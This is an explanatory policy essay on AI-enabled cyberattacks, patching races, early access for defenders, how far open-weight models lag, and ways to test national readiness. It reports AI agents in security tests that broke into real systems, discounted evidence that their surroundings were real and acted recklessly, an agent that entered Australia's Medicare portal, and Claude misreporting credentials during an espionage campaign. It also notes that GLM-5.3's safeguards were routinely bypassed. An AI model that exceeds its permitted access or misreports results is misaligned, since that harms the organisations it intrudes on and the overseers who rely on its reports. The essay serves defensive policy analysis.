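In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each intrusion. Claude reported some login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

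China denied involvement, and outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check its account. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the model ran on the company's servers. If the group had used an open-weight model, the developer would not have seen the campaign.

The models then improved quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's review of frontier trends reports that a later version completed that simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Mythos had also found thousands of serious flaws in real software, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* by New Zealand's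 NCSC.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder test that imitates the network of a well-protected research company and has no planted weaknesses. AISI published the results on 1 December, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

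The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and nobody was defending it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic standards.

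### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, detected an intrusion on the night of 26 November 2026 and took a range of online services offline as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online on 2 December, but pensions and disability payments were not (Semblen, *UK DWP cyber-attack*).

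The role of AI is less certain. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated AI tools, and later in the same answer said he was confirming an AI-enabled attack. The Prime Minister's Office wrote only that the evidence "suggested" one. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) points out that the government has not said whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government also has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. The department had found no evidence that anyone took customers' data, although some of the affected systems held it.

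KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* reports that Canada made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day, and that neither government has shown its evidence. Speed alone would be weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary attack software also works much faster than a person. The DWP attack shows that an intrusion can take a large department's services offline for days, but it is not yet clear how much AI contributed.

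### Intrusions that nobody ordered

An AI-enabled intrusion doesn't require a malicious person. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed logins.

In September, Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

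Such cases weaken deterrence as a defence, because the threat of prison may deter a criminal but not an agent that treats a real company as part of an exercise. The victim also can't tell at first whether the intruder works for a foreign state or is an AI agent that has strayed outside a test. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a security executive as saying that an OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. Closing exposed accounts and watching for unusual activity work against both kinds of intruder.

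### The race between patch and attack

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it. Suppose an organisation or a whole country patches half of its remaining vulnerable machines every *h* days, and attackers need *t* days after the patch comes out to build a working attack. The share of machines still exposed when the attack is ready is

exposed share = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

If *h* is 30 days and building the attack also takes 30 days, half of the machines are exposed. If AI cuts the building time to one day, 98% are exposed.

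| Time to build the attack | Half patched every 30 days | Half patched every 8 days | Half patched every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 7% | Almost none |
| 7 days | 85% | 55% | Almost none |
| 1 day | 98% | 92% | 13% |

Patching somewhat faster therefore does little against an attack that takes a day, so the NCSC now asks organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours instead of days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time for fixing known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. If those were the times taken to fix half the weaknesses, 55% would now still be open to an attack that took a week to build, down from 91%.

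Defenders fare better if attackers have to work through their targets slowly. If half of the remaining unpatched machines are patched every 30 days, the average machine is exposed to a working attack for about 22 days when the attack takes 30 days to build, and 42 days when it takes one day. Patching twice as fast cuts the 42 days to 21, which makes up for the attackers' gain. But an automated attacker may try every exposed machine on the first day, when patching twice as fast has reduced the exposed share only from 98% to 95%.

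Organisations also patch less regularly than the formula implies. They update some machines at once and forget others for years, and a forgotten machine stays exposed no matter how quickly they patch the rest.

Installing patches within hours has its own risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Organisations can limit this risk by updating a few machines first and the rest an hour or two later. They also need a way to undo a bad update quickly.

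### Software that repairs software

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The best public test was the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team built a system that had to search large programs for flaws, write patches and check that the programs still worked, without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost per task was about $152.

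AI has since repaired software in everyday use. Google reported in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. In a series of internal events, British officials used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, then patched them. The Linux kernel project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said government teams were finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find.

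These discoveries create work for the people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because too many people were sending worthless AI-written reports. Better models write better reports, but somebody still has to decide whether a proposed patch is safe, because a patch can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover. Even a safe patch doesn't protect a hospital that can't install it.

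### Giving defenders the model first

Developers can also give defenders a head start by letting them use new models first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access to a programme called Project Glasswing, which included about a dozen large organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The company also promised up to $100 million worth of free use. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does something similar for approved security workers, and the American order of June 2026 provides for "trusted partners" who get models early.

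In the patching example, suppose defenders get a new model 30 days before attackers do and have patches ready on the first day. If attackers take a day to build an attack, 49% of machines are still unpatched when it is ready, compared with 98% without the head start. If defenders need 20 of the 30 days to find the flaws and write the patches, 78% are still unpatched. The second case is closer to what happened with Mythos. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

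Giving defenders a head start works only while attackers have no comparable model, and open-weight models soon follow closed ones. The developer or the government also has to choose who gets early access. A wider programme protects more people but is harder to keep secret. If each partner has an independent 1% chance of leaking its access, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 partners and over 99% with 500. Programmes therefore tend to begin with large companies that already have good security teams. This makes sense when those companies write widely used software, because a repair to Windows also protects small councils. Starting with large companies does much less to protect specialised programs that only a few hospitals use.

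### Proofs instead of tests

Engineers can prove that some attacks on a program are impossible. In formal verification, they state a property precisely, for example that no input can make the program read memory it should not. Then they write a mathematical proof, and a small, well-understood program checks every step. Unlike a test, the proof covers every input it describes, not just the ones somebody tried. If AI writes the proof, nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any mistake.

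There is good evidence that verified software withstands attack. In another DARPA programme, researchers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter around seL4, an operating system core with a proof of correctness. Professional hackers who had access to one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls. But the seL4 proof took 20 person-years, although the core has fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

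AI is now reducing the effort that formal software verification takes. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use. In some cases it had to patch bugs first. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

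The guarantees are narrower than "secure" suggests. One of the proofs, for example, shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover longer inputs, other kinds of failure, or programs that do several things at once. People also have to check that the stated property is the one they need, because a correct proof of the wrong property will not protect them. Nor do proofs stop an intruder with a stolen password, and the NCSC's account of recent attacks suggests that such ordinary weaknesses still matter most. The method is most valuable for small pieces of code that millions of systems share.

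### Sharing warnings and setting deadlines

If a bank, a university and a government agency all use AI to search the same program for flaws, its maintainers may get three reports of one flaw and none of another. A clearinghouse, such as the one the American order of June 2026 set up, collects these reports. Its staff remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real, rank them by danger and send the reports to whoever can fix the flaws. They can also arrange for a patch to come out before the details of the flaw do.

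A clearinghouse holds a list of unrepaired flaws, which makes it an attractive target. A participating intelligence agency may also be tempted to keep a good flaw for its own spying. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, relied on a tool leaked from the NSA. The clearinghouse therefore needs a firm rule that maintainers get every report promptly. It also needs steady funding. CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, nearly lost its American funding in April 2025, and CISA extended the contract only at the last moment.

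Organisations don't always fix the flaws they know about, so the US government also uses binding directives. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and civilian federal agencies have to fix each one by a deadline, which has usually been two or three weeks, or less in an emergency. That is slow if attackers need only a day. CISA can set shorter deadlines, but agencies need enough staff to meet them, and CISA lost about a third of its own staff in 2025. Its directives also don't bind hospitals, states, cities or private companies.

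### Working without the computers

When an attack succeeds, the damage depends largely on how well the organisation can work without its systems. According to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept making regular pension and benefit payments while its websites were down, although some claimants reported late or missing payments. It also moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines.

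Manual fallback of this kind is valuable but has limited capacity. If each of the 600 took 30 calls a day, they could help 18,000 people, while the department serves millions. It works best for urgent cases, so an organisation has to decide beforehand which cases those are. Staff also have to practise, because a nurse who has never used a paper drug chart will be slow with one and may make mistakes.

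Backups let an organisation restore its data instead of paying a criminal for it, as long as the criminal can't reach the backups too. But restoring a large network can take weeks, because staff have to check each system before reconnecting it. Backups also can't undo a theft, so someone who has copied a hospital's patient records still has them after the hospital restores its own.

### Why hospitals, councils and small suppliers gain last

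The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England and led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, by the health service's estimate. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it exploited almost two months earlier. Using AI to find the flaw sooner would hardly have helped, because the hospitals' problem was installing the patch.

Their reasons are mostly still valid. A hospital can't easily shut down a ward's computers for an afternoon. A scanner may run on an old operating system that only its manufacturer can update, and replacing it could cost as much as several nurses' salaries. Councils also have old systems and tight budgets. A supplier with ten employees may have no security specialist. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

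Defenders face organisational obstacles that attackers don't. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an NCSC argument that begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive ones are political. An attacker's question, such as whether a weakness can be exploited, has a clear answer that an AI agent can look for by itself. A defender has to persuade managers to pay for a new server or accept a firewall change that might break something, and an AI product can't approve the spending itself.

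Weak suppliers put strong organisations at risk too. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood for several London hospitals. The hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments even though their own systems were working. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. In late 2026, British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use, as Pylas reported.

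One solution is for service providers to take over security work from small organisations. If a council uses an online service, the provider can patch it for every customer on the same night. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has proposed working with cloud and telecommunications companies to defend the systems that most organisations rely on. This would probably help small organisations more than giving them more instructions. But a successful attack on a shared provider can hit thousands of customers at once.

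### Britain's bill and action plan

Britain is trying to raise security standards through legislation and funding. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed, would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face higher fines for breaking the rules. The government also plans amendments on serious AI incidents and near misses.

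The bill would not have covered the DWP. The government has so far promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to its own services. Fines deter a department less than a company, since the money only moves from one public account to another, but the reporting duties and inspections would still be useful. In January 2026 the government admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed, and that it could not secure all its organisations against known vulnerabilities by 2030.

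The National Cyber Action Plan for the wider economy was first due by the end of 2025. The government launched it on 9 December 2026, after a House of Lords committee had warned that ministers appeared complacent (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). The Budget provides £194 million for its measures, which include a £60 million "Cyber Shield" that uses AI to strengthen national defences, and a centre in Manchester to train specialists (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of "national reckoning"*). The government will also change the law so that security companies can test organisations' defences without risking prosecution.

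The most disputed measure bans public bodies and some operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to criminals who have locked their data. Supporters argue that criminals will leave hospitals alone if hospitals can't pay. Critics can answer that a hospital without good backups may then lose its systems for weeks while patients wait.

Cheap AI makes a ban on ransom payments harder to rely on. If an attack costs $168, as in AISI's test, and a victim who pays gives $100,000, the criminal breaks even if about one victim in 600 pays. Real attacks have other costs, but a ban that most victims obey may still leave criminals enough profit to continue. Attackers who want to cause disruption or steal secrets don't need a ransom. The ban is most useful when combined with funding for backups and rehearsals, because a hospital that can recover by itself has little reason to pay.

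The rest of the plan relies mainly on persuasion. In *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, Martin found almost no new legal duties apart from the ransomware measures. The plan asks businesses to sign up for free warnings, rehearse their recovery and demand basic security from their suppliers. Voluntary appeals have a poor record. When the government launched a cyber pledge in July, fewer than 15 of the 350 largest listed companies signed, although ministers had written to each of them. The best argument for the voluntary approach is that small firms can't afford many new duties, but that is a weaker reason to exempt the largest firms, which could also help their suppliers meet the standard.

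### The long run and the transition

There is a good case that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. A software company can run the best model on its own code before selling it, while an attacker usually has to start from the finished product. One repair also protects every customer. When Anthropic introduced Mythos, it compared such models with fuzzers, tools that feed random data into programs to find flaws. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they also became a standard tool of defence.

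Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each AI search finds a random tenth of those that are left, which the defenders then fix. After 20 rounds, about 12 flaws remain, and after 44, only about one does. An attacker who uses the same model will then find very little.

In the example, nobody adds new flaws. If each month's new code brings ten more and the company searches once a month, the number of flaws never falls much below 90. With ten searches a month, it falls to about five. Defenders can therefore win even while the code keeps changing, but only if they search and repair much faster than they write new code, and AI also speeds up the writing.

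David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to act by themselves. An attacker whose agent breaks something can try again, but a defensive agent that disconnects the wrong machine in a hospital may stop an operation.

Both sides can be right, since one describes well-maintained software some years from now and the other describes today's networks. But the transition can do permanent harm, because better software later can't undo deaths during an outage or the theft of secrets by a foreign state. There may also be many transitions, since each more capable model can find flaws that the previous one missed. An organisation that takes six months to apply one round of patches will still be working on it when the next round begins.

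For this reason, the slowest organisations deserve a larger share of the effort than they now get. A dozen of the world's richest companies are already using the best models available to search the same browsers and operating systems for vulnerabilities. Another search of that software will probably prevent less harm than replacing a council's unsupported server or paying for a hospital to practise working on paper for a week.

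## How long does a society have to prepare, and how can it test its readiness?

How soon the next round of patches arrives depends partly on how long a new ability stays with the few developers who reach it first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Attackers can't use the ability yet, but defenders know that attackers soon will.

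Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into the models. Toner thinks tracking chips could limit who builds the most advanced models of the day, because training one takes an enormous computing cluster. Tracking can't permanently contain a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because the cost of building a model with that ability keeps falling, as Bernardi and colleagues also stress. Toner still favours limited controls that delay the ability's spread.

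Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, because preparation can start before the ability exists. If a society has *F* months' warning and the ability then takes *W* months to spread, a defence that takes *B* months to build will be ready in time only if

*B* ≤ *F* + *W*

Suppose a hospital needs a year to install reliable backups, and a new hacking ability spreads in five months. The hospital has to start seven months before any model has the ability.

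### How far open-weight models lag

The adaptation window, *W*, is the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes available to almost anyone. Researchers can estimate it by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated network attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network-attack comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, AISI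 found that the gap was broadly unchanged.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag was six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between a closed model from March (157) and two from April (162 and 165). Some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch counted back from October, whereas AISI compares release dates. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of four or five months, and the two estimates roughly agree.

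*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used general benchmarks and found a shorter lag. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed one that was 64 days old. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. On AISI's simulated attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. An open model can therefore catch up in general ability sooner than in hacking.

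The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, so public benchmarks probably make open models look closer than they are. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, as an attacker might, so these results may understate what the models can do.

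Five months is a reasonable working estimate of how long a society has to prepare for hacking with AI, but not for everything else. There is no time left to prepare for voice cloning or the identification of anonymous writers, because anyone can already use tools that do these things. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology.

A window also closes gradually. Toner thinks it often takes a couple of years before a gaming chip can run what once needed a world-class cluster. But attackers can rent computing power. AISI's standard simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro at its advertised price, though DeepSeek completed less of the attack.

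### A window that closed in August 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately gave defenders time to prepare by releasing Mythos Preview only to a selected group of them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare (Uren, 2026). GLM-5.3, released in August, could also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

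Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the maker of GLM-5.3. Epoch also still ranked GLM-5.3, an open model, slightly below Mythos Preview. Even so, defenders had exclusive use of this kind of ability for only about four months.

A flood of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says response teams were under strain but sees this as a sign that the system was working, since people were finding and fixing flaws. That is plausible, though it also means much of the repair work came after the window had closed.

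### Institutions and five-month windows

The table compares some typical institutional timescales with a five-month window. The hiring time is the US federal average for 2023, and the scanner lifespan is a rough estimate.

| Process | Time | Number of five-month windows |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring one civil servant | About 100 days | 0.7 |
| Turning Britain's AI taskforce into AISI | 7 months | 1.4 |
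| Getting the EU's AI Office from founding decision to official operation | 18 months | 3.6 |
| Getting the AI Act from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | 63 months | 13 |
| Replacing a hospital scanner and the computer that runs it | About 10 years | 24 |

These times can also get longer. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, a delay of more than three windows. In a Chinese article on the Act, Gao (2026) reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market surveillance.

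An institution can act much faster once it has its powers. The AI Office's enforcement powers took more than five years to create. It sent its first formal requests to developers 22 days after those powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A society therefore needs its laws, trained staff, access agreements and budgets in place before an ability appears. Tests may also need to exist beforehand, since building one like AISI's Zero Energy can take a whole window. Hospitals can't replace old equipment within a window, but they can disconnect it from the internet.

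During the window, people can take measures that need no new law or organisation. Software makers can search their code with the new model and fix the flaws they find. A bank can require a call-back before large transfers, and a council can close forgotten accounts. A cyber agency that already sets patching deadlines can shorten them. These measures are much easier for an organisation that has a list of its computers and someone to call at night.

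### If AI is a normal technology

People who argue for hurrying assume that AI will keep changing quickly and that society will feel the effects soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, and think each step has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Safety concerns slow adoption further, because a tool that does well in tests can fail in use. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.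 Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast the methods improve, because most benefits and harms come from using AI rather than developing it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours resilience over drastic controls. It notes that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. AI models have no such bottleneck once their weights are public.

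Attackers, however, don't have to redesign a factory or satisfy a medical regulator. If institutions change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, most of the delay will affect defenders. The next five months could therefore be dangerous for hospitals even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the wider economy.

### If AI research speeds itself up

Many people inside the companies expect a much faster pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, which gives this view some support but doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

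Faster progress could shorten each window or make several overlap. If *r* dangerous abilities appear each month and each takes *W* months to spread, the average number of open windows is *r* × *W*. With one new ability every ten months and a window of five months, the average is 0.5, so a cyber agency has time to recover between windows. With one every month and the same window, it has to prepare for an average of five at once.

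Toner admits that adaptation might fail in such a world. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to adapt. Toner's argument covers people misusing AI, but not losing control of AI systems. Backups and patches help protect a hospital from a stray AI agent, but they don't stop a developer from building a system that nobody can control.

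Several capacities are worth building on either view. A tested backup protects a hospital whether a cyberattack comes next year or in fifteen years. Call-back rules pay for themselves by preventing ordinary fraud, and limits on buying location data protect people from today's software. Independent testers are also useful on both views. They reduce uncertainty, which Narayanan and Kapoor make a main goal of policy, and someone who expects rapid acceleration needs them even more, to learn when it begins.

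The two views lead to different conclusions about a power to halt training. If AI research is about to be automated, a state without that power may not get a later chance to halt training. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think drastic intervention would do more harm than good. An unsure government can create a procedure for halting training and the means of checking compliance now, and set a high threshold for using them.

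### Does slowing down buy time?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

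The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so a run that starts in January can use whatever the company's researchers have learned since November.

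Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will not use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training. This wait is shorter than a six-week delay, but it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the experiment lasted throughout a period of rapid acceleration. Amodei wants a law that sets the waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would gain about two months. Lifland's estimates all come from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

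Delaying a new ability can shorten the adaptation window. Suppose Anthropic could reach a new hacking ability at the start of March, and an open-weight rival will reach it at the start of August. Defenders with early access to Anthropic's model would have about 22 weeks to prepare. If Anthropic waits six weeks and the rival doesn't, they would have only 16. The rival may also be delayed if it was learning from Anthropic's models, but that isn't guaranteed. Giving defenders the model first is therefore more useful to them than delaying it, as long as nobody leaks it.

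The six weeks could still be useful. A thief who copied the weights would immediately end the time defenders have to prepare, so better security protects that time. By that standard, the delay succeeds if Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, which the METR researchers working inside the company may be able to check.

A longer delay requires other developers to slow down too. Amodei noted that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He thinks stopping development entirely is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the most capable systems safe will take many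 years. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The two disagree mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe, which forecasting cannot settle.

### What readiness indices count

Several indices score countries on their readiness for AI or cyber attacks. The Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, one of the most widely used, has been used to assess more than 85 countries. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then place the country at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic", in areas such as strategy, training, laws and technical standards.

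This shows whether a country has the institutions but gives little evidence of how well they work. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes a household in Amman with a smart camera in its living room. Jordan has a data protection law and a cyber security strategy, and both count towards its score. Yet a domestic worker there may not know that the camera sends pictures to someone's phone, or know of any authority that would take a complaint. A country can also score well for an awareness campaign that reached hardly anyone.

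The indices don't agree with one another either. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven AI readiness indices with average correlations of 33% to 47%. Squaring those figures shows that scores on one index explain only about 11% to 22% of the variation in scores on another.

Britain illustrates the gap between policies and performance. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union put Britain in the top tier of its cyber security index. Less than two years later, the British government admitted that its approach to government cyber security had failed.

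Indices cost little to compile, cover many countries and show where a law or an agency is missing, which is often the first problem to fix. They do not reliably show which of two well-organised countries would cope better with an attack.

### Drills and stress tests

Banks have to show how they would perform in a crisis. In a stress test, a supervisor imagines a severe recession and calculates how much each bank would lose and whether it would have enough capital left. When American regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups in 2009, they found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. They published the results and made those banks raise the money.

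A test can give false reassurance if its scenario understates the main danger. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue three months later. The test had not allowed properly for losses on government bonds, which were the main danger at the time. An AI exercise based on last year's attacks could mislead in the same way, so its designers should use the newest frontier models to plan the attack.

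Red-team drills test defences more directly. In the Bank of England's CBEST programme, hired specialists imitate known attackers and try to break into a bank's real systems, usually without telling the staff who defend them. A health service could run similar drills with AI agents, but after the escapes of 2026 it would first need reliable limits on which systems the agents can reach. It could also switch off one ward's records for a day, with extra nurses present, and count how many medicines are given late.

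A civil defence exercise is of little use if nobody acts on the results. In October 2016, about 950 British officials and health workers spent three days responding to an imaginary flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They found that the country could not cope with a severe one. The government kept the report confidential until 2020, after a real pandemic had begun. Exercises therefore need a published result, a named person responsible for fixing each problem and a date for the next test.

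### One test for each capacity

The following tests measure performance instead of policies. Each gives a number that a country could compare from year to year.

| Capacity | Test | Result to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testing of models | A developer plants hidden dangerous abilities in a model and gives it to the testers | Share found within 30 days |
| Incident reporting | An inspector plants a harmless fake incident in a developer's agent logs | Hours until the oversight body hears of it |
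| Skilled officials | Experts insert errors into a developer's safety report | Share of errors the officials catch |
| Privacy | A random sample of people try to find out who holds recordings of them and have them deleted | Share who succeed within a month |
| Judging synthetic content | A verification desk gets real and fake recordings whose origin the organisers know | Share judged correctly within three hours |
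| Cyber defence | Inspectors follow one important security fix to hospitals and councils | Days until 95% of affected machines have it |

The reporting test addresses a complaint by Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. According to Gao, Benifei said the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The privacy test is based on the household in Amman, so its sample has to include tenants and domestic workers as well as the people who bought the cameras.

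The cyber test should measure time from when the repaired code becomes public, which can be well before users get the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It worked out the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing power. Even a hospital that installs every update on the day it arrives could have been exposed for weeks.

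Organisations will try to look good on any published number. A verification desk could refuse to judge difficult recordings, and a hospital could leave old machines off its list. Inspectors should therefore choose which recordings and machines to test, change the selection each year and count a missing answer as a failure.
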